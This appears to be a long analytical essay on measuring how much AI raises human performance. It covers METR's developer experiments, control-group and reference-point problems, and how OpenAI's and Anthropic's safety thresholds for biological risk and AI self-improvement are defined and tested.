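| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Hourly pay | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Neither later result rules out that AI made no difference, but the evidence of a change between the experiments is clearer. The ratio of time with AI to time without it fell 31%, from 1.19 in the first experiment to 0.82 among the returning developers. If the two results are independent and their intervals are 95% intervals, the interval for that fall runs from about 5% to 50%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But six of the original 16 developers did not return, and those who did may have submitted different kinds of tasks.

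### Missing developers and missing tasks

METR's main worry is that the second experiment lost the developers and tasks for which AI was most useful. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

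Random assignment cannot correct for this, because developers made these choices before the coin flip. The comparison is still fair for the tasks they submitted, but those tasks no longer represent their work. Let *w* be the share of working time (as it would be without AI) that goes to withheld tasks. If AI saves a share *s*₁ of the time on submitted tasks and *s*₂ on withheld ones, then

$$\text{overall saving}=(1-w)\,s_1+w\,s_2$$

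Suppose AI saves 5% on the submitted tasks and 50% on the withheld ones, which make up 40% of the work. The overall saving is 23%, but the experiment measures 5%.

Several other problems affected the data, and not all of them make AI look less useful than it is:

| Problem | Likely effect on the measured speed-up |
|---|---|
| Developers who expect the most from AI decline to take part | Too small |
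| Developers withhold tasks on which they expect AI to help most | Too small |
| Pay falls from $150 to $50 an hour | Too small, because more people refuse and withhold tasks |
| Developers leave some tasks unfinished when they cannot use AI | Too small, if they abandon the slowest tasks |
| Developers do other work while an agent runs | Too small if they count all the waiting time, too large if they forget time spent supervising |
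| Developers choose different tasks because they have agents | The time saved can overstate the gain in value |
| The quality of the finished work differs with and without AI | Too small if AI users do better work, too large if they do worse |

Unlike withheld tasks, unfinished tasks undermine the random assignment, because developers abandon them after the coin flip. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

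METR considers the refusals and withheld tasks the most serious problems, so it thinks the measured speed-up is probably a lower bound. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much these problems matter. Across all the published data, AI reduced task time by about 6%. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. For the developer who benefited most, it was an estimated 25%.

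TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half resembled the high end of the data, which raised the overall saving to about 20%. TFD deliberately leaned towards high values and does not present this figure as a best guess. It isn't an upper limit either, because the missing tasks may lie outside the observed range. For example, cutting a task from 20 hours to two saves 90%.

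METR is considering several new designs. More people might agree to work without AI if the experiments were shorter and paid more. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would stop them from withholding particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. Giving everyone the same task would prevent them from choosing tasks, but the task would be less like their ordinary work.

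### Asking people to imagine working without AI

Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but respondents have to guess what they would have achieved without it. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, doctoral students and company founders. The median respondent reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. The median for speed was 3 times as fast. METR had expected the increase in speed to be larger than the increase in value, since people also use AI for quick tasks of little value.

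Using the same wording for three dates, METR found a steady rise in the perceived gain in value:

| Date | Median gain in value |
|---|---|
| March 2025, from memory | 1.3× |
| March 2026 | 2× |
| March 2027, forecast | 2.5× |

The March 2025 figure refers to a time when the developers in METR's first experiment were working more slowly with AI than without it. The survey covered different people doing a wider range of work, so the two results could both be right. But the experiment's developers overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points on average, and the survey respondents may have made a similar mistake.

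METR also examined the seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It found public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier experiment. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so respondents may be unusually interested in AI.

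The survey and the second experiment both suggest that AI helped technical workers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how much more. The survey also shows why control groups are becoming expensive. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this figure weak evidence, but if it is even roughly right, many people will want a lot of money to join a control group.

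### Why uplift changes

Even if no developers or tasks were missing, two uplift figures from different years would not show why uplift had changed. The AI may have improved, people may have become better at using it, or people without it may be doing better or worse than before.

In the invented laboratory task, suppose that in Year 1 novices solve 10% of the problems with a search engine and 20% with the newest AI. By Year 2, everyone also has free chatbots. The control group uses them and solves 16%, while novices with the newest AI solve 32%. The risk ratio is 2 in both years, so it doesn't show that both groups improved.

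A third group in Year 2, which uses the AI from Year 1, makes it possible to separate the causes. This group solves 24%, compared with 20% for people who used the same AI a year earlier. If the participants and tasks are similar, then:

| Source of change | Calculation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI better | 24/20 | 1.2 |
| The AI is better | 32/24 | 1.33 |
| People without the newest AI do better | 16/10 | 1.6 |

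The improvements in skill and in the AI multiply to 1.6, and the improvement in the control group cancels them exactly.

Between METR's two experiments, the AI improved and developers had more time to learn how to use it. In the first experiment, only 44% had used Cursor before. The control condition may also have changed, because developers could still use search engines when AI was forbidden, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge that search engines sometimes use AI. More control participants may also cheat by using AI as chatbots spread, although Sehgal and colleagues detected no rise in AI-assisted submissions on their research platform over more than three years.

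Skill with AI matters most for decisions with long-term consequences. A company that releases a model needs to know both how well people use it today and how well they will use it after several years of practice. One expert Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that studies confuse the two.

Measuring the change in skill requires keeping the old AI available. Another interviewee found that a model refused more requests after an update, and that researchers could no longer use the earlier version. Paskov and colleagues suggest that AI companies guarantee access to fixed versions during a study. For comparisons over several years, the companies would have to keep those versions available for much longer.

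METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned people to work with Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning (further training of an AI model) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

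Both groups did the same task, so withheld tasks could not bias the result, and nobody had to work without AI. The pilot gives good evidence that Fable 5 is more useful for this kind of work, where a program can measure success. It does not show how much faster either group was than people without AI would have been.

### People who never had AI and people who lost it

In 2021, a control group consisted of people who had never used a modern chatbot. Most control participants today have used one and have to do without it during the study. One developer in METR's second experiment compared this to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If people do worse after losing AI than if they had never had it, uplift will look larger.

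*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three experiments on this question with 1,222 participants in total. The researchers gave one group access to GPT-5 during a series of fraction or reading problems and then removed it without warning. The control group never had it. Both groups then answered the same three final problems without AI:

| Experiment | Correct, never had AI | Correct, after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, after losing AI |
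|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. This excluded about 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers instead screened participants with a preliminary test without AI, and the gap shrank to six points, which is the better estimate for fractions.

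Part of the effect may come from lower motivation rather than lost skill. Participants' pay did not depend on their answers, and they could skip a problem without penalty. On the reading problems, skipping could account for up to seven of the 13 points. In the second fractions experiment, people who mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between these two groups of users.

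Participants had used AI for only about ten minutes, and the researchers tested them immediately afterwards. The effect could disappear within hours or grow with years of daily use. The results are good evidence that a control group that has just lost access to AI can do worse than one that never had it, but they don't show how much worse habitual users would do.

Using AI does not necessarily teach people to do the work themselves. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a trial with 573 consultants. Those given ChatGPT and training in its use did better than the control group on data science tasks outside their expertise. But there was no evidence that they were better at answering technical questions afterwards without ChatGPT.

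Let *A* be the success rate with AI, *N* the rate of people who never had it, and *D* the rate of people who have lost it. Then

$$A-D=(A-N)+(N-D)$$

Suppose novices solve 30% of the problems with AI, 10% if they never had it, and 8% if they had it and lost it. AI raises their score by 20 points over what they could do before it existed, but losing it lowers their score by 22. The risk ratios are 3 and 3.75, respectively. The comparison with people who never had AI shows how much it has added to human ability, but an employer thinking of cancelling its AI subscription needs the comparison with people who have lost it.

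If the developers in METR's second experiment had lost some of their ability to work unaided, the experiment would exaggerate AI's benefit, partly offsetting the effect of the missing tasks. They had probably lost little, given their median of ten years' experience, but nobody measured this. Recruiting only people who have never used AI would avoid the problem, but such people are becoming harder to find in many professions. Those who remain may also differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as working in offices that ban AI.

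### Fixed, renewed and chained references

Researchers can track uplift over several years against three kinds of reference. A fixed reference, such as a search engine without AI, stays the same every year. A renewed reference is whatever people ordinarily use that year. With a chained reference, researchers compare each new AI with the one before it and multiply the results.

Here is the invented task again, extended to a third year. All the figures are success rates:

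| What novices use | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine without AI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Ordinary tools of that year | 10% | 16% | 30% |
| Previous year's newest AI | – | 24% | 40% |
| Newest AI | 20% | 32% | 50% |

The three methods give quite different risk ratios:

| Reference | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 20/10 = 2 | 32/10 = 3.2 | 50/10 = 5 |
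| Renewed | 20/10 = 2 | 32/16 = 2 | 50/30 = 1.67 |
| Chained | 20/10 = 2 | 2 × 32/24 = 2.67 | 2.67 × 50/40 = 3.33 |

With a fixed reference, uplift rises from 2 to 5, which reflects both better AI and more skilful users. Researchers can obtain the Year 3 reference figure in two ways. They can recruit a new control group and restrict it to a search engine. This keeps the benefits of random assignment, but most of the group are now AI users working without AI. If their success rate falls to 8%, measured uplift rises to 6.25 even though the assisted group has done no better. Researchers can also reuse the 10% from Year 1. Nobody then has to give up AI, but the 10% becomes a human baseline instead of a control group, and any difference in ability between the Year 1 and Year 3 participants is counted as uplift.

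Using a company's past as a fixed reference has the same weakness. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

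The people in the comparison can change as well. The eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output is an average over active contributors, which the company defines as anyone who has contributed code in the past 12 months. Kwa (2026) points out that if sales staff began to write a little code, the average would fall even if engineers were as productive as before. Kwa doubts that such changes have had much effect.

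Tasks go out of date too. METR's example of an engineer who writes documents and changes code showed that measured uplift depends on whether researchers use the old mix of tasks or the new one. Keeping the old mix makes figures from different years easier to compare, but the tasks gradually stop matching the work people do.

A renewed reference is the natural choice for judging what a new AI adds to the tools people already have, but multiplying its yearly results overstates the total gain. The product of 2, 2 and 1.67 is 6.7, although success has risen only fivefold. This happens because ordinary tools lag behind the newest AI. In Year 2, for example, people with ordinary tools succeed 16% of the time, which is below the 20% that people with the newest AI had already reached in Year 1. Part of the rise from 16% to 32% therefore repeats progress already counted in Year 1.

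The chained figure for Year 3 is 3.33 because it leaves out the improvement in people's skill. Everyone in a given year's comparison has had the same time to learn, so each link measures only the difference between the AI systems. Skill accounts for another factor of 1.2 in Year 2 and 1.25 in Year 3, and multiplying 3.33 by both factors gives the fivefold rise. METR's comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 could be one link in such a chain.

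The practical advantage of a chain is that nobody has to work without AI after Year 1. But like any indirect comparison, it is less precise than a direct one. With 100 people in every group, the three experiments take 600 people in total, and the 95% interval for the chained 3.33 is about 1.4 to 8.1. A direct comparison of 50% with 10% in Year 3 takes 200 people, and its interval is about 2.7 to 9.3.

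More than 60% of the variance in the chain comes from the Year 1 comparison, where only ten people in the control group succeed. Researchers who plan a chain should therefore put extra participants into the link that includes people without AI, which is also the hardest link to repeat later.

### Biocreep

Medical researchers call a related danger biocreep. Once an effective drug exists, it may be unethical to give patients a placebo, so researchers often test a new drug against the existing one. In a non-inferiority trial, the new drug passes if it is not worse by more than an agreed margin. Doctors may accept a slightly weaker drug because it is cheaper or has fewer side effects. If that drug then becomes the standard treatment, the next one only has to come close to it.

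Suppose a placebo cures 50% of patients, the original drug cures 70%, and the margin is ten percentage points. If each new drug's cure rate is four points lower than its predecessor's, the fifth successor cures 50%, no better than the placebo. Researchers who compared each drug only with its predecessor would miss this, because every drop was well within the margin.

The equivalent in AI safety runs in the opposite direction. If a company accepts any model that raises novices' success at a dangerous task by at most four percentage points over the previous model, success can rise from 10% to 50% in ten releases. Each release passes the test, so the company will miss the total rise unless it adds up the increases or compares new models with an earlier reference.

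When researchers multiply the increases measured between successive AIs to estimate the total, random errors partly cancel, but errors in the same direction compound. For example, participants may do badly with an older AI because they have forgotten how to work around its weaknesses, which would make each new AI look too good. If every comparison were 10% too high, the total would be 33% too high after three comparisons and about 2.6 times the true figure after ten. Researchers can check for this by occasionally comparing the newest AI directly with one from several years earlier. If the result differs clearly from the total calculated over the same period, errors have accumulated.

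### The "boiling frog" and the outdated reference

A renewed reference can hide a large change that happens gradually. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that fails to notice slowly heating water. In the invented task, novices with the newest AI went from solving 20% of the problems to solving half, but someone who saw only the renewed ratios of 2, 2 and 1.67 would think AI was becoming less important. If the task is a step towards a weapon, many more people can now complete it, so the lower ratio in Year 3 is not reassuring.

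Paskov and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which an outdated reference no longer reflects what people would really do. By Year 3, a novice without the newest AI would use the ordinary tools, rather than a search engine from before chatbots, and solve 30% of the problems. Withholding the newest AI would therefore lower their success rate by 20 percentage points, not the 40 calculated from the fixed reference. A company that used the fixed figure to decide on a release would attribute to the new model abilities that people already had.

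The renewed comparison is therefore the right one for a decision about a single release, as long as the people concerned can actually get the older tools. The fixed comparison is right for a question about AI as a whole. A government that wants to know whether laboratories need stronger protection may need neither ratio, because the 50% success rate shows what novices can achieve. That rate can be compared between years only if the tasks and participants are similar.

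Researchers can run both comparisons by adding a third group that has only a search engine. To save money, they could include this group only every few years. They could also pay its members well for short sessions so that fewer refuse. While they can still recruit people who have never used AI, researchers could record how well those people perform. A later study could use that record to judge whether its own control group has lost some unaided skill, if the researchers kept the tasks, the scoring rules and a description of the participants.

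## Reference points in AI companies' safety thresholds

AI companies publish frameworks that set capability thresholds at which they add special safeguards to a model. Many of these thresholds concern uplift, and the choice of reference point can decide whether a model crosses them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its High threshold for biology and chemistry at the point where a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. It measures that assistance against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. In the invented laboratory task, the newest AI raises novices' scores 20 points above what they could achieve with a search engine in 2021, but only six points above what they can achieve with last year's chatbot.

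### The thresholds in force in late 2026

OpenAI still uses 2021 as its reference year. It repeated the wording in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with new laws in California and the European Union. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the older framework, mainly to cover safeguards during training. In November, it was still rating new models as High or Critical. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development.

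Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 2026, uses a mixture of dated and undated references. The main thresholds at the two companies are:

| Company and threshold | Whose performance | Compared with | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited use of the tools then available | 2021 |
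| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Experts developing a new threat, or the AI working with laboratory equipment | Not stated | None |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | The AI, or attackers using it | "Existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks | None |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | OpenAI's researchers | Their own earlier level | 2024 |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, Critical | The AI as a researcher, or the company's pace of progress | For pace, the company's earlier progress | 2024 |
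| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Not stated | None |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | A well-funded team that includes recent PhDs | For example, a world with only the best AI of the time | 2023 |
| Anthropic, automated research | The AI replacing its research staff, or the company's pace of progress | For pace, progress without significant help from AI | None |

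If a threshold doesn't specify a reference year, people can disagree about whether an AI model has crossed it. Under Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, the question is whether AI can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and the answer could depend on whether those people would otherwise have a search engine or last year's chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out a similar problem with thresholds about expert-level work, many of which do not specify whether the human experts also have AI. For instance, OpenAI's newer framework describes one level of autonomy as "broadly equivalent to an expert human" on long, complex tasks. Experts now normally work with AI, so this could mean the level of an expert with AI or the quite different level of an expert without it.

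Anthropic's threshold for new weapons combines a counterfactual with a human baseline. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace a world-leading specialist whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic suggests that there might be hundreds of such specialists, and that the counterfactual might be a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Those models included GPT-4, so this reference point is more demanding than OpenAI's 2021 one.

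### Thresholds for AI research

OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement also has two reference points. A model reaches the threshold if its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to the researchers' level in 2024. The engineer is a human baseline that determines how large the effect must be, and the researchers' 2024 level is the starting point.

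The simple model that Kwa used for Anthropic's code output gives a rough idea of how much an assistant could raise a researcher's output. Suppose a researcher splits their time equally between coding and other work, and output is the square root of the product of the two. Alone, the researcher produces √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. If the assistant is an engineer who takes over all the coding, the researcher can do other work full time, and together they produce √(1 × 1) = 1. Output therefore doubles, provided that the engineer codes as well as the researcher and needs no supervision. If supervision takes a fifth of the researcher's time, output is only about 1.8 times as high. METR staff's estimates for Anthropic, which ranged from about 1.6 to more than 2.5, suggest that leading companies are already close to this level.

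OpenAI's ratings are consistent with that. In July, the company rated all three GPT-5.6 models below High for self-improvement in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A system card is a company's report on the testing of a new model. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached High but GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, did not, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

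A control group cannot directly measure uplift relative to 2024, because it would show how researchers work without AI now, often with more experience than they had then. Comparing today's output with OpenAI's records would have the same weakness as Anthropic's code figures, since other changes at the company would count as uplift. The wording is also hard to apply to people who joined after 2024, because they have no 2024 baseline at OpenAI.

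The two companies' thresholds for the pace of progress differ in size as well as in reference point. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold is to produce a new model generation in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain this for several months. Anthropic's threshold is only a doubling, measured against both the rate it would expect and the fastest progress it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

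Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms together normally multiply effective computing power by nine in a year, twice the pace means multiplying it by 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. If progress grows with researchers' speed raised to the power 0.55, as Greenblatt suggested, and nothing else changes, the necessary researcher uplift is

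$$2^{1/0.55}\approx 3.5 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 5^{1/0.55}\approx 19$$

for Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's fivefold increase, respectively. The exponent is uncertain, but a company could clearly pass OpenAI's High threshold long before it reached Critical.

In its November assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled. This is good reason to think the company is near its threshold, but it does not show that Anthropic has crossed it, because the estimate is uncertain and the threshold concerns AI capabilities in aggregate.

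### How a threshold becomes a test

To test OpenAI's High threshold for biology directly, researchers have to turn each part of its wording into a choice about the experiment:

| Wording of the threshold | What researchers have to decide |
|---|---|
| "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Whom to recruit |
| Tools available in 2021 | What the control group may use |
| Create known threats | Which harmless tasks can stand in for the real ones |
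| "Meaningful" assistance | How large a gain is enough |

Existing studies are limited by their choice of participants. Few of the ten novices who answered most of the biology questions in Zhang and colleagues' study had the technical background that OpenAI describes. The Active Site trial is a closer match, since half of its participants had backgrounds in biological subjects.

The threshold doesn't specify a number for "meaningful", and different numbers lead to different decisions. The confidence interval for the risk ratio in the Active Site trial ran from 0.24 to 2.62. A company that required a threefold gain could conclude that the AI of mid-2025 fell short on this workflow, while a company that required only a doubling could not rule out that the AI had met its threshold. If researchers choose the number after seeing the results, they can reach whichever conclusion they prefer.

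Reed and colleagues reviewed three company reports from spring 2025 and found that none of the companies had specified concrete results that would prove its conclusions about a model's abilities wrong.

OpenAI starts with automated tests of the AI alone. The company sets a score for each test in advance, and a model that reaches it may have crossed the threshold. OpenAI can then commission deeper studies, including laboratory trials, before a group of senior staff weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company tests versions of its models that rarely refuse dangerous requests, to learn what a determined attacker could get from them.

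These automated tests are better at ruling out danger than at proving it. If an AI does much worse than experts on questions about laboratory problems, it probably cannot replace their advice. If it outperforms them, novices may still be unable to follow its advice, as the Active Site results suggest. OpenAI accepts that some of its tests can help rule out a new level of capability but cannot establish that a model has reached one.

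Even to rule out danger, a test must be hard enough. On the easier version of the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI's o1 scored the same as its successor o3, which suggested that nothing had changed. Reed and colleagues report that o1 scored 35% on the harder version, nine points below o3.

For its 2025 report on Claude 4, Anthropic also ran a controlled trial of how much AI helps people plan and acquire biological weapons. The trial matches the wording of a threshold more closely than a quiz does, because it measures what people achieve with the AI. But a good plan is only part of making a weapon, and McCaslin and colleagues caution that such a trial is less valuable if outsiders cannot examine its methods.

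When the evidence is unclear, a company can act as if a model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, an AI that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. This is sensible when studies are slow and a mistake could be very harmful, but it means that a High rating is not evidence that anyone has measured uplift.

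### What the newest system cards measure

Many of the newest biology tests measure the AI alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate groups of tests for the High and Critical levels in biology, along with others that it calls informational. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three of the newer ones, none of which involves people working with the AI:

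| Test | What the AI does | What its work is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Bio-Probe | Estimates the chance that an experiment will support a hypothesis | 21 unpublished results from seven academics |
| EUREKA-Bench | Invents and carries out methods for making predictions in biology | Results withheld from the AI, with novelty graded separately |
| Sequitur Research's laboratory test | Carries out a simulated laboratory workflow | How much of the workflow it can complete |

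These tests are relevant to whether AI could help experts do new science, or do it without them. Those abilities are closer to the Critical threshold than to High. But without scores from people on the same tasks, it is hard to tell whether a result is unusual. Predicting 15 of the 21 experiments correctly, for example, would be impressive if specialists got 10 right, but not if they got 18.

Older tests also remain in use. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) lists open-ended questions about laboratory protocols and a virology test that requires selecting several answers. Tests of this kind have expert baselines from earlier work, which OpenAI can reuse instead of recruiting new experts. Comparing a model with these baselines is sound only if the questions, scoring and conditions have stayed the same.

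Another common reference point is the previous model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares many of Astra's safety results with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), based on tests it ran for OpenAI, describes mixed changes in biology scores, with no clear jump over earlier models. These comparisons are useful for spotting sudden progress, but a model can be no better than its predecessor and still be far above a threshold defined relative to 2021.

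One reason for relying on tests of the AI alone is that they are faster. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. The laboratory sessions in the Active Site trial took eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis. To run such a trial before every release, companies would have to wait much longer or test an earlier version and assume the final one is similar.

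The fixed reference year also makes new trials less urgent. If a model crosses a threshold based on 2021 tools, its successors normally will too. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology, including the cheapest. Once a company accepts that its models exceed the High threshold, another trial with novices would not change the rating. It could still show how far above the threshold the models are, which helps in deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

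### Testing a 2021 threshold today

A control group in 2026 does not show what novices could have done in 2021. Let *A* be the assisted group's success rate, *C* the rate of a control group working today without AI, and *P* the rate that similar people would have achieved with the tools of 2021. The threshold concerns *A* − *P*, which is

$$A-P=(A-C)+(C-P)$$

The trial measures only the first bracket. Suppose *A* is 30%, *C* is 13% and *P* is 10%. *C* is higher than *P* because better databases and videos have appeared since 2021 and the control group's search results include some AI-written text. The trial would measure a gain of 17 points, although the gain over 2021 is 20. If the company had decided that 18 points was meaningful, it would wrongly conclude that the model was below the threshold.

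If people without AI do at least as well today as they would have in 2021, a trial that uses them as controls may understate a model's gain over 2021 but won't overstate it. A measured gain above the threshold is then good evidence that the model has crossed it, while a smaller gain leaves the question open. But if control participants have lost unaided skills through years of using AI, they could do worse than they would have in 2021, and the trial would exaggerate the gain.

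If the control group can use ordinary chatbots, the measured gain is smaller still, and the trial is almost useless for showing that a model is below a threshold that uses 2021 as its reference point.

Researchers can come closer to the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's threshold by blocking AI and limiting searches to pages published before 2022. This would remove most AI-written text, although page dates are not always reliable. Some evaluators have described a control group with "2023 level online resources", which would fit OpenAI's threshold poorly because those resources could include ChatGPT. To match Anthropic's 2023 reference point, researchers would have to give the control group AI models from that year, if these are still available.

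Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns teams with millions of dollars designing and spreading a weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. No ethical trial could test the full process. Researchers can test harmless parts of it, but specialists will have to judge the process as a whole.

### Should thresholds use past or current alternatives?

Supporters of using currently available tools as the reference point argue that a company should be responsible only for marginal risk, meaning the risk beyond what those tools create. If an attacker can get nearly the same help from another model, withholding a new one prevents little harm and may deprive doctors and biologists of a useful tool.

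Anthropic makes a version of this argument about competition in its policy. It reasons that if a careful developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

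A past reference point captures increases in risk that companies can miss when each considers only its own marginal risk. Suppose two companies each have an AI that would raise novices' success rate from 10% to 30%. If one has released its model, the second can truthfully say that its own release adds nothing. Once both models are out, either company can also say that withdrawing its model alone would achieve nothing. A comparison with 2021 would show the 20-point increase, even though neither model now has any marginal risk.

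Marginal risk is also much harder to measure. Using the same kind of test as the Active Site trial, researchers need about 65 people per group to have 90% power to detect a rise from 10% to 30%, but about 930 per group for a rise from 24% to 30%. A trial with about 75 people per group, as Active Site had, would miss the smaller rise about four times in five. A company that ran such a trial could easily report "no significant uplift over existing tools" for a model that provided real uplift.

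The relevant comparison is with the best help an attacker can actually get. That help might come from a weaker model with no safeguards, rather than the most capable rival model, if the rival's safeguards prevent attackers from using it for weapons.

OpenAI uses both kinds of reference, for different decisions. It measures a model's capability in biology against 2021, and it only tracks a type of risk if existing tools without advanced AI, such as those of 2021, could not already produce the same outcome. When deciding on safeguards, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already create. If it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may relax its own under three conditions:

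- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

Using both references is better than using only one. The comparison with 2021 shows when AI as a whole has created a danger, and the comparison with current alternatives shows how much one company can do about it alone. But the third condition is weak if the rival has almost no safeguards, because OpenAI could then loosen its own considerably and still be more protective than the rival. The policy's strength therefore depends largely on how carefully the company checks that overall risk has not risen, and a small trial would be a poor way to check that.

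### Novices or experts?

A second dispute is about whose uplift thresholds should measure. The case for novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose a country has 10 million people with a basic technical background and 100,000 specialists, and one person in a million in each group would attempt an attack. That gives ten novices and 0.1 specialists. If AI raises the novices' chance of success by one percentage point and the specialists' by 50 points, the expected number of extra successful attacks is

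$$10\times 0.01=0.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1\times 0.5=0.05$$

A tiny gain for novices can therefore matter more than a huge gain for specialists. But if a specialist's attack would kill ten times as many people, specialists again account for most of the expected harm. Nobody knows these numbers well enough to calculate which group's gain matters more.

One reason to use experts as the reference point is that they will probably benefit from a new AI before novices do, because they know which questions to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. A company that waits for novices to succeed may get its warning too late. Past attacks also give some reason to focus on experts. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate training in science, and American investigators concluded that a government biodefence researcher was behind the anthrax letters of 2001.

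Expert uplift is harder to measure. Experts are scarce and expensive, and their abilities vary so much that two small groups may differ substantially by chance. Having each expert do similar tasks with and without AI, in random order, would reduce the effect of these differences. Experts may already succeed at standard procedures most of the time, so for those tasks researchers could measure time saved instead of success.

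Both companies set thresholds for more than one level of skill, but OpenAI's leave a gap. In its newer framework, the lowest tier for these weapons covers minor uplift and lower barriers for experts, the middle tier covers novices making known weapons, and the top tier covers experts creating new ones. An AI that greatly helped experts make *known* weapons does not clearly fit either upper tier. Such an AI would probably help novices too, but if experts benefit first, there could be a dangerous period before the AI reaches the novice threshold.

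Testing people between the two extremes could give an earlier warning. Graduate students in a neighbouring field, for example, have laboratory skills but lack specific knowledge that AI could supply. They are also easier to recruit than leading virologists.

### The EU code of practice

OpenAI wrote its newer framework partly to comply with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so the framework shows how one company interprets the code. McCaslin and colleagues describe tests of dangerous capabilities as a key part of the code. Companies also have to explain how they assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning severe harms from the most advanced models.

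OpenAI's definition of risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers both concerns in the dispute about novices and experts. It includes AI that significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors and AI that significantly increases the harm they could do. Trials with novices test for the first danger better than the second.

OpenAI says it assesses risks by combining tests of its models with outside research, expert advice and monitoring after release. It does not commit to a controlled trial for each model or set rules for what a control group may use. It does promise to record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, and what foreseeable conditions might change that judgment. If the judgment rests on an uplift study, those conditions could include a new technique for getting better results from the same model, or evidence that the control group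 secretly used AI.
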